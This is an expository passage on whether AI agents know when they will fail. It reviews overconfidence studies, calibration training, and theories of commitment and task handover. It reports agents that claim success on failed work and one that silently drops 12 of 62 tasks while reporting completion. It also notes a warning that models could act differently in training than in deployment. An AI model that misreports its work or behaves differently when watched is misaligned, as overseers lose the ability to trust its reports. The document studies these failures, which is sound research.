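Clinicians' method of measuring anosognosia does apply to agents. In one test that Beccherle and colleagues describe, a patient and a caregiver each rate how well the patient can perform everyday actions. The difference between the two scores indicates how severe the patient's unawareness is. An agent's overconfidence is a similar difference, and calculating it also requires an outside measurement of the agent's performance.

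### Self-reports and outside tests

Dai and Fan argue that a model should be "the source of truth about its own condition". Their best argument is that a settings file records what someone configured, which may differ from what the computer does. On Apple's Metal backend, for example, the software multiplies a 32-bit file at half precision, although the file is still labeled 32-bit. The code from the special token reflects the actual arithmetic. A self-report is also immediate, while tests of the agent's work can take weeks to reveal a decline.

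But their own results show why a model's report about itself needs checking. The modified models cannot tell when they are running on an uncalibrated backend, and if the chat software leaves out the special token, they give a wrong report instead of none. Outside methods can also detect a change in precision, for instance by comparing a model's outputs with those of a reference model. A probe like the one Izawa and colleagues used does not rely on the model's own report, but it needs access to the model's internal states, which a company that pays to use a model over the internet may not have.

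Giving models this ability also carries a risk. Developers use dropout during training, and Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model that recognizes it could behave differently in training than in deployment.

If the shop's agent reported a change in precision, the engineers could run the usual test tasks on it that day and compare the results with those of a stored copy. A report of normal precision would not justify skipping the next scheduled test, because the agent could still be working from a bad note or with a broken tool.

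## How well language-model agents predict their own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from recalling facts to completing multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug by editing files and running tests.

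An agent that accurately predicted its failures would not need to identify their cause. If the online shop's agent predicted that it would fail at payment changes, the engineers could take over that work before anyone found the outdated note. But most experiments test whether a model can predict the limits of an ability that stays the same. There is much less evidence on whether a model lowers its predicted chance of success when its ability declines.

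### Predictions before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt, and warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the model attempt the task. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve the task before making its prediction.

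Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed at them. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models ranked tasks less well, as measured by AUROC, than several of the other models.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that compared people with four language models on trivia questions, predictions of football results and a picture-guessing game. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates when asked afterwards how well they had done.

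### Learning from nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues next tested whether models learn from their failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid one dollar if the code passed all its tests and cost one dollar if it didn't. The model received the result immediately, and the full history stayed in its context. The researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

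The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model worked through all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so half of the contracts were solvable overall. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profit rose. But its AUROC did not improve, so it had become no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, though their AUROC improved only slightly.

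The rules of the game explain how this is possible. Let *a<sub>S</sub>* be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and *a<sub>F</sub>* the share of unsolvable ones. Since half of the contracts are solvable, the average profit per contract in dollars is

½*a<sub>S</sub>* − ½*a<sub>F</sub>* = ½(*a<sub>S</sub>* − *a<sub>F</sub>*)

A perfect judge would earn 50 cents per contract. Now suppose that a model rates ten contracts as follows (the figures are invented):

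| Stated probability of success | Solvable contracts | Unsolvable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 |

If the model accepts every contract that it rates above 50%, it accepts all ten, wins five dollars and loses five. If it accepts only those rated 90% or higher, it wins four dollars and loses two, a profit of 20 cents per contract offered. Its estimates, and therefore its AUROC of 0.72, are the same in both cases. Accepting only the contracts rated 95% would reduce the profit to 10 cents, so raising the threshold helps only up to a point. It would not help at all if the model ranked contracts no better than chance, because *a<sub>S</sub>* and *a<sub>F</sub>* would then fall equally.

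Barkan and colleagues found that a model almost always accepted a contract if its stated probability of success was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. A contractor who cares only about average profit would set this threshold at 50%, but the models' thresholds were higher, as a risk-averse person's would be. A modest drop in stated confidence could therefore push many contracts below the threshold.

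The models' decisions improved more than their self-knowledge did. After nine contracts, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%, although half of the contracts were unsolvable. The experiment also gave the models unusually good conditions for learning. They received a verdict immediately after each contract and were explicitly advised to become more careful, whereas the shop's agent may wait two weeks for an engineer's review.

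### Predictions about larger tasks

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines in four files. For each of three models, one copy did the work and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the problem and the existing code but could not run or change anything. After the work, it could also read the finished changes. In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

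| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

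All three models were very overconfident, and seeing the finished work did not help them identify the failures. In one task, a model had to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before seeing a solution, it estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name the browser's engine used for the setting. After reading a plausible but wrong solution, it raised its estimate to 82%. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what made the task difficult.

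Predictions made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made afterwards for all three models, but the study is so small that each difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for predictions made before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 for those made afterwards. The intervals for Claude are about as wide.

Asking agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success and sometimes exposed a real fault. One solution, which failed, added a new identifier to the list of fields that a library website retrieves from its database. An agent doing an ordinary review gave the solution an 85% chance of working. An agent asked to look for bugs found that another part of the code would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it a 25% chance.

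GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful work and 12 points for failed work, so subtracting a constant would have had about the same benefit. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that searching for bugs helped those two models tell failures from successes, but they could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 and *p* = 0.09). The search cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

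Agreement among the three models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, they made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct, or about 11 tasks out of 100. Gemini's average predicted chance of success was 99%, so the models must nearly always have agreed that the work would succeed. After looking for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct, or about 17 tasks out of 100.

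In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own solutions and the other's, so favoring their own work does not fully explain the overconfidence. Both rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. A reviewing model from another company may therefore have the same bias toward predicting success.

### Confidence that rises or falls during the work

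In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, allowing up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the agent how likely it was to succeed. They expected the predictions to improve as the agent learned more about the task.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Its confidence rose quickly on tasks it went on to solve, which at first improved its AUROC. Its confidence on the tasks it went on to fail then caught up, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models recovered some of this loss when the researchers asked them to reflect on the work they had submitted. Most OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success as they worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned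 before acting did no better than those that didn't.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend for Claude Opus 4.5. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, below the actual success rate of 27%. The other two models' estimates also fell, but less steeply.

In Barkan's experiment, the agent doing the work predicted its own success, while in Kaddour's, a separate copy of the agent made the prediction after reading a record of the unfinished work. A working agent has a plan for the remaining steps, whereas a reader sees incomplete code and perhaps several failed attempts. Kaddour's study also used harder tasks, different models and a differently worded question. Any of these differences could explain why the results conflict, and neither study varied them one at a time.

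Neither trend would be much use as a warning of failure. Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of attempts, by an average of 46 points in successful attempts and 38 points in failed ones. Stopping the attempts with the largest drops would have ended slightly more of the successful ones.

Other signs of uncertainty also seem to appear late in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several established uncertainty measures on five models doing long research tasks. The measures predicted failure only weakly until the agent had completed 80% to 90% of its steps. This fits the finding that coding agents tend to write down unresolved contradictions near the end of a failed attempt.

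### Training an agent to predict the outcome

Barkan and colleagues told their models that accurate predictions mattered, and the models were still overconfident. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used training instead of instructions. At each step of a task, the agent states its confidence *c* that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the outcome *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training program gives every step the reward

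1 − (*c* − *Y*)<sup>2</sup>

This is the Brier reward, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed the squared error as a score for weather forecasts in 1950. To see which answer earns the most, let *p* be the true chance of success given everything that has happened so far. With probability *p*, the squared error is (1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup>, and with probability 1 − *p* it is *c*<sup>2</sup>. The average squared error is therefore

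*p*(1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*c*<sup>2</sup> = *p* − 2*pc* + *c*<sup>2</sup> = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

and the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

The agent's answer affects only the last term, which is zero when *c* = *p* and reduces the reward otherwise. The best answer is therefore the true probability. If the chance of success is 20%, the average reward is 0.84 for an answer of 0.2, 0.80 for an answer of 0 and 0.48 for an answer of 0.8.

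Many other rewards lack this property. With a reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, the average reward is 1 − *p* − *c*(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is below one half, this average is highest at *c* = 0, so the agent would learn to predict certain failure for a task with a 40% chance of success.

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agent attempted each task six times, and training rewarded it for succeeding and for stating accurate confidence. Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence reward and trained a control agent only to state its confidence in the right format.

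| | Untrained | Format only | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.201 | 0.188 | 0.189–0.203 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.082–0.163 |
| Calibration error | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| AUROC in the first three steps, all tasks | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| AUROC in the first three steps, within the same task | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

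Hathidara calculated the calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bands of stated probability, then averaging the gap between the mean prediction and the actual success rate in each band, weighted by the number of predictions in the band. Much of the fall in this error, from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts went on for longer, so an agent that predicted 5.7% every time would have almost no calibration error.

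None of the four versions used the Brier reward alone. One added 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), a bonus that is largest at *c* = 0.5, to keep the agent from always answering 0 or 1. With this bonus, the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward is (*p* + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with a 5.7% chance of success should state about 18%. That version's average confidence was 16%, which suggests that the bonus caused part of the remaining error.

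The AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned to recognize failures. It rose in the first three steps with all four rewards. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that this figure combines: knowing which tasks the agent usually fails, and recognizing that the current attempt is going wrong when another attempt at the same task would succeed. The within-task AUROC in the table measures the second ability by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. None of the rewards clearly improved it. The overall gain came mostly from knowing which tasks were hard for the agent, and it appeared as early as the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on its actions.

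The training method may explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, every step of every attempt has the same label, and the agent learns to state low confidence on that task. It can learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one only on tasks with mixed results, and only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had them. On TextWorld, a second text-based simulation, within-task AUROC did improve in the first three steps, but Hathidara could not establish whether the confidence reward caused the improvement.

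Over whole attempts, a rule that only counts steps and treats longer attempts as more likely to fail had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for the trained agents' confidence. In the first three steps the rule was no better than guessing, so the agent's confidence is most useful at the start and a step counter is more useful later.

An agent trained like this might learn that it often fails at the shop's database migrations, and the engineers could use its estimate to assign that work in advance. They would still need another way to find out whether a particular migration had gone wrong.

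### Newer models

More recent models have different biases, but researchers have not measured them all in the same way. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before taking any action. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average prediction was 13 points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. All the models gave lower predictions on the harder benchmark, but their overconfidence still grew by two or three points.

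In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs without seeing the original source code and then estimate their own scores, from 0 to 100, on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself more than 90 when its actual score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86 for each of two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

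Opus 5 could overrate its work as well as underrate it. On one very large program, the source code of PHP, both Opus 5 and Sol recognized that the work had gone badly but still gave themselves about 70, when the actual scores were 7 and 14.5. The models made these estimates of quality after the work, so the estimates do not show how well they predict success beforehand. For the newest models in the study, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured only predictions about time.

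A more capable agent can also be less likely to report its failures. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer-use tasks. The weaker agent solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger agent solved 290 and never declared failure, though it failed 71. When the stronger agent reported completing a task, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the weaker agent.

It is also unclear whether good predictions reflect self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict their own behavior in tests such as whether they flatter users or exploit flaws in how they are graded. The leading models' predictions matched smaller models' behavior about as well as they matched the leading models' own, and were equally accurate when the question did not refer to the model itself. The predictions seemed to reflect greater knowledge of AI assistants in general, without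 any greater knowledge of the particular model making them.

Predictions of working time show a similar pattern. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's early tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted that most of the programs would take them about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, close to its estimate, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. Since both models gave similar estimates despite working at very different speeds, Opus 4.8's accuracy may not show that it can predict its own speed.

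### When the ability changes

This matters because general knowledge about AI, or about which tasks are hard, does not change when one agent gets worse. The shop's outdated note does not change the wording of a payment request, so a prediction based on the request would be as high in June as in March. Models in *Blind Spots* lowered their estimates for harder tasks, but they could see the difficulty in the task description, which would not reveal a silent fault in the agent.

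Training of the kind Hathidara used does not remove this problem and could make it harder to notice. The agent learns how often it succeeded under training conditions. If its harness breaks a month later, its confidence will still reflect the working harness, and the owner may trust that confidence more because it used to be accurate.

No published study seems to have secretly lowered an agent's ability and measured whether its stated probability of success fell to match. The closest is probably *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which ran three models on tasks with a fixed set of tools, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful attempt. This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that 95% of those were impossible.

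The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it was not. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of the impossible cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Skill at the original tasks was a poor guide to this judgment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on those tasks, 60%, but wrongly continued in 55% of the impossible cases. Having one model plan the task and another carry it out greatly reduced these errors, and the best pair wrongly continued in only 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest this helps because a planner has to list the tools a task requires, which reveals that one is missing.

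These agents had an easier problem than the shop's agent, since they could compare the task with the list of available tools. They also gave only a yes-or-no answer, so the experiment does not show whether a partial loss of ability would lower their confidence by the right amount.

In two other experiments, the loss was harder to notice, but agents were not asked for probabilities. In *Experience Rot* (2026), a tool changed its behavior without notice after agents had used it successfully. The experienced agents had stopped checking its results, so they failed but reported success. When the tool's documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. Labels with the tool's version number and pointers to its documentation did not reliably reveal that the old way of using the tool no longer worked. Checking the stored result did, but required additional model calls.

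*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) took away an agent's record of its own actions in the game Battleship, where players fire at hidden ships on a grid. Without the record, a Claude Opus model kept repeating its preferred opening. It fired at an average of only 2.8 different squares per game and scored 0.4 hits. A weaker Llama model, which chose its shots less consistently, covered 16.5 squares and scored 2.6 hits. The experiment was small, with only eight boards per condition, but it shows that a capable agent can lose more than a weak one from the same fault and fail to adjust its behavior.

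A direct test of whether an agent's predictions reflect a loss of capability would not be difficult. Researchers could record the agent's predictions and results on a few hundred tasks, introduce a fault such as an outdated note or a search tool that silently omits matches, and then repeat the measurement on comparable tasks. If the success rate fell from 80% to 50% while the average prediction fell from 85% to 79%, the predictions would have reflected only 6 of the 30 percentage points lost. A third group of tasks, with a harmless change to the agent's memory or tools, would show whether the agent had responded to the damage or just to something unfamiliar.

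## Deciding whether to continue, drop or hand over a task

Even with an accurate estimate of its chance of success, an agent still has to decide what to do with the task. Suppose the online shop's agent can either attempt a payment change or give it to an engineer. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success, *G* the gain if it succeeds, *L* the loss if it fails and *C* the cost of a handover. An attempt is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If the owner simply counts a handover as a cost, it is worth −*C*. The agent should therefore attempt the task when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*C*, which is the same as

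*p* > (*L* − *C*) / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 1, a loss of 1 and a handover cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9/2, or 45%. The threshold changes a lot with the loss.

| Task | Loss from failure | Attempt above |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a page that anyone can change back | 0.2 | 8% |
| A payment change that engineers would have to redo | 1 | 45% |
| A payment change that could charge customers twice | 9 | 89% |

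Suppose the agent puts its chance of success at 73% when the true figure is 35%. These were GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate and actual success rate when it judged finished work in Kaddour's experiment. With a loss of 1 for failure, the agent expects an attempt to be worth 0.73 − 0.27 = +0.46, but the actual average is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. A handover would have lost only 0.10. Overconfidence does harm here only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, so an agent that estimates 95% when the true figure is 60% still makes the right choice.

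The rule so far ignores how well the next worker will do. If that worker succeeds with probability *q*, a handover is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *C*, and the agent should keep the task only if

*p* > *q* − *C* / (*G* + *L*)

If success gains 1 and failure loses 1, the 45% threshold is right when the successor has a 50% chance of success. If an engineer would succeed 90% of the time, the agent should keep only tasks on which its own chance is above 85%. If that engineer is so busy that a handover carries a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to 40%.

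### A cheap test before the decision

An agent can often learn more before it decides, for example by rehearsing a database change on a copy of the database. Suppose the rehearsal works in 90% of cases where the real change would succeed and in 20% where it would fail. If the true chance of success is 35%, the rehearsal works 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 44.5% of the time. If a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a handover −0.1, an agent that goes ahead only after a successful rehearsal, and otherwise hands the task over, averages 0.315 − 0.130 − 0.555 × 0.1 ≈ +0.13.

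How much the agent expects to gain from the rehearsal depends on its own estimate.

| Agent's estimate (true chance 35%) | Result without rehearsal | Result with rehearsal | Gain the agent expects | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.10 | +0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 73% | −0.30 | +0.13 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 99% | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that estimates 73% has the most to gain from the rehearsal but would not give up 0.2 for it. The agent that estimates 99% gains nothing, because a failed rehearsal would lower its estimate only to about 93% and it would still go ahead. An owner who suspects overconfidence should therefore make the rehearsal compulsory and decide in advance that the agent will hand over the task if the rehearsal fails. The rehearsal must also be able to fail. The tests in the shop's old folder pass whether or not the payment code works, so they should not change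 anyone's estimate.

### When an agent may give up a commitment

An agent that recalculated its odds after every step could start and abandon the same task several times as its estimate moved around 45%. Researchers who study rational agents have asked what should hold an agent to a goal and what should release it. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave an influential answer in 1990. In the slightly different version in Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, an agent has a persistent goal if three things are true:

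1. It believes that it has not yet reached the goal.
2. It wants to reach the goal at some point.
3. It will go on wanting this until it believes that it has reached the goal, that nobody ever will, or that its reason for having the goal no longer holds.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) compares agents that give up their intentions under different conditions. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Suppose the shop's agent intends to move all refunds to a new payment provider.

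| Type of commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | If the new provider closes | If the company changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Continues | Continues |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | Stops | Continues |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops in both cases because Rao and Georgeff do not allow an agent to have a goal it believes it cannot reach. They also describe a mixed type that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means it has chosen.

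In their logic, a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded, even if it hasn't. This is because they assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can drop one only by believing that it has succeeded. A language model may behave similarly if its owner accepts only reports of success. The stronger agent in *CURA*, for example, never declared failure.

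Shapiro and Brewka's *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* says that theories of agents commonly assume an agent should drop a goal it believes to be impossible. A degraded agent can seldom be so sure. Its chance of success may have fallen from 80% to 35%, and a single-minded agent would carry on even at 5%. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) set out to connect the logic of intentions with decision theory, which uses probabilities. A simple way to combine them is to use two thresholds. The shop's agent could accept a task if its chance is above 45% and give it up only if its chance falls below 35%. Small changes in the estimate would then not cause a handover, and this would reduce the expected payoff by at most 0.2 per task in the example with a gain and a loss of 1.

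The definition of a persistent goal also distinguishes what the agent cannot do from what nobody can do. If its search tool is broken, the agent may be unable to find every sales tax calculation, but an engineer still can. The agent therefore keeps the goal and can hand over the task to achieve it.

### The duty to tell the others

Levesque and colleagues asked what changes when several agents share a goal. In their example, two drivers form a convoy, with A leading and B following until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver has only a private intention to do this. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off without B. Even if both drivers are considerate, A may see B pull over with engine problems, conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

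A joint commitment prevents this. A member who privately concludes that the team has reached its goal, or never can, stops working toward it but must tell the whole team. The others can keep working without constantly checking on each other, because they can rely on being told if their work has become pointless.

In this theory, the duty lasts until there is mutual belief, meaning that both sides believe the goal is impossible, believe that the other believes it, and so on, so sending a message is not enough. A log entry that no engineer reads does not create mutual belief, which is a good reason to count a handover as complete only when someone accepts the task. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* goes further, arguing that a party to a joint activity needs the others' agreement to leave early. Under that rule, the shop's agent could not return a half-finished migration just by announcing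 it.

Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the members can always reach mutual belief eventually. But an agent can't report a fault if it has crashed or hasn't noticed the fault. They mention that one way around this problem is to give the commitment an expiry date. The shop's engineers could agree that any payment task without a confirmed result after five days comes back to them.

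### Returning a task and dropping it silently

Silently dropping a task can cause a much larger loss than returning it, because the owner doesn't know that someone else needs to take over. Suppose a shop loses 0.05 for each day a payment task is unfinished. If the agent returns the task and an engineer starts on it two days later, the shop loses 0.1 from the delay. If the agent says nothing and the owner finds out after 40 days, the shop loses 2, which is twice the loss from a failed attempt. An agent can also silently drop part of a task. The agent in an earlier example corrected 50 of 62 tax calculations and reported that it had finished, in effect dropping the other 12. A task record kept outside the agent can reveal a missing task, but someone would have to check the result to find those 12 calculations.

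A handover is more useful if the next worker doesn't have to start over. Xu proposes that a handover to a person include the full log, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when the agent stopped, and an explanation of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. For a half-finished migration, the state of the task is probably the most urgent item, because an engineer who repeats a completed step could damage the data.

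Xu's experiment provides little evidence about whether such handovers help. With the supervising agent, 84% of 517 runs succeeded, compared with 76% of 512 runs without it. Handovers cannot explain this difference, because there were only three and only one of those runs succeeded. The average run also lasted about 0.1 milliseconds, far too short for a person to take over.

### Robots that take over stalled tasks

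A team can also recover when the failing member says nothing. Parker, in *ALLIANCE*, described a control system in 1998 in which robots take over each other's tasks without a leader or any negotiation. Each robot keeps a number for every task it is able to do. Parker calls this number the robot's motivation. It works as follows:

1. The motivation starts at zero and rises as long as the robot's sensors show that the task still needs doing. It rises quickly if no teammate is working on the task and slowly if a teammate has recently announced by radio that it is.
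2. The slow rate applies only for a limited time. If the task is still unfinished after that, the motivation rises quickly whatever the teammate announces.
3. When the motivation reaches a threshold, the robot starts the task and announces it.
4. If the robot has worked on the task for a set time without finishing, it yields as soon as a teammate starts the same task. After another set time, it gives up even if nobody has taken over.

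Parker calls the growth of the number "impatience" and the readiness to yield "acquiescence". In symbols, a robot's motivation for one task at time *t* is

*m*(*t*) = (*m*(*t* − 1) + *impatience*(*t*)) × *s* × *b* × *n* × *a*

The last four factors are normally 1, and any of them can reset the motivation by becoming 0. This happens when the sensors show that the task no longer needs doing (*s*), when the robot is busy with another task (*b*), when a teammate starts the task for the first time (*n*), or when the robot itself gives up the task (*a*). Each teammate can trigger the *n* reset only once, so that a failing robot cannot block the task forever by repeatedly restarting it.

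Suppose a robot takes over its teammate's task when its motivation reaches a threshold of 100. Its motivation rises by 2 per minute during the 30 minutes it allows the teammate, and by 10 per minute after that. It reaches 60 after 30 minutes and 100 four minutes later, so the robot takes over after 34 minutes. An extension called L-ALLIANCE sets these rates from experience, using the average duration of recent attempts at the task plus one standard deviation.

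In Parker's main example, robot A unloads boxes from a truck and robot B carries them to a conveyor belt. A's camera gets dirty and A can no longer find the boxes, but it doesn't detect this and keeps announcing that it is unloading. B detects that no boxes are arriving, becomes impatient and starts unloading, and A yields. This handover doesn't require anyone to diagnose the camera or A to notice that it is impaired. The weakness is that A may then try to carry boxes to the conveyor belt, and the dirty camera will probably make it fail again.

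Parker tested the system on three small wheeled robots that had to find two mock waste spills, move them and report progress. When the experimenters blocked the searching robot, a second robot took over. Its side sensors had failed in earlier runs, so it used a search method that did not need them. When the experimenters removed a robot that was moving a spill, the reporting robot took over that spill, and the two remaining robots paused occasionally to report.

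Parker's *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* describes another test, in which two robots pushed opposite ends of a long box. After the experimenters switched one robot off, the other paused for about five to eight seconds, then went to the far end and began pushing the two ends in turn. When the missing robot returned, its partner went back to pushing one end. A slower, six-legged robot later replaced one of the pair, and the remaining wheeled robot pushed less often to match it. Once the six-legged robot was alone, it walked away from the box because it could not reach the other end.

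Parker logged more than 50 runs of the cleanup and 30 of the box pushing. These proof-of-concept tests show that robots can take over from each other, but not how often this goes wrong. The robots could also easily check progress by whether the boxes had arrived. If a second agent judged the shop's payment work by the tests in the old folder, it would conclude that the work was finished and never become impatient.

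Parker contrasts ALLIANCE with systems where agents bid for tasks. Those systems usually assume that the winner will finish the job. If the agents were language models and each bid its stated chance of success, tasks would also tend to go to the most overconfident one.

### Tasks that pass back and forth

If every agent gives up after a while, a task could circulate without anyone finishing it. Parker proved that an ALLIANCE team will complete its mission, unless a robot fails, under these conditions:

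- For every task, the team has at least one robot designed to do it.
- Every robot will eventually become impatient enough to start any unfinished task it can do.
- Each attempt lasts long enough to reduce the remaining work by at least some fixed amount.
- The robots never add to the work.

The proof works because a finite amount of work can be reduced by a fixed amount only a finite number of times. If a robot fails, only the tasks it was designed to do and those that depend on them can remain unfinished.

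Language-model agents can easily break the condition about progress. Suppose a task needs 60 minutes of work, and each agent keeps it for 20 minutes but spends the first 15 reading the log. Each attempt then makes five minutes of progress, so the task takes 12 attempts and four hours. If the reading takes all 20 minutes, the task never gets finished. The same problem arises if an agent discards its predecessor's code and starts again, or if it adds to the work, like Parker's hypothetical cleaning robots that spill garbage on the floor while emptying the bins.

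The owner could require each agent to leave tested partial results, and could lengthen the minimum time an agent keeps a task. A limit on handovers is also sensible. If three agents have given up on a task, the task itself may be the problem, and it should go back to the owner.

### Choosing which goals to drop

A loss of ability can also leave an agent unable to finish all its tasks, even if it could do each one separately. If the shop's agent becomes slower, for example, it may not have time for everything. Planning researchers call this an oversubscription problem. The planner has to find the set of goals with the highest total value that it can achieve with the available time and resources.

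Dropping the least valuable goals first does not always give the best plan, because the same work can serve several goals. Suppose the agent has ten hours left before a holiday sale.

| Goal | Value | Hours of its own | Shared preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the product search | 9 | 7 | None |
| Merge duplicate customer accounts | 6 | 2 | Copy the customer database (5 hours) |
| Correct old addresses | 6 | 2 | Copy the customer database (5 hours) |

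The product search has the highest value, and also the highest value per hour if each goal's time includes its own preparation. But it takes seven hours, and neither of the other goals fits into the remaining three. The two database goals can share one copy, so together they take nine hours and have a value of 12. If the agent has also become less reliable, the planner should replace each value with the average result of an attempt, as in the decision rule.

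These values should come from the owner, since an agent that sets them itself can justify dropping almost anything. The owner may also mark some goals as compulsory. A goal that doesn't fit can stay on the list as inactive and become active again if time frees up or a missing tool returns. But the owner needs to know that nobody is working on it.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

After choosing its goals, the agent can either adapt the old plan or make a new one from scratch. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared these approaches in *Plan Stability* (2006). They measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. For example, a repair that replaces two of a plan's ten actions with three others gives a distance of five. A new nine-action plan that shares four actions with the old one gives a distance of 11, because it drops six actions and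 adds five. In their experiments with automated planners, repair preserved more of the old plan and could also be faster.

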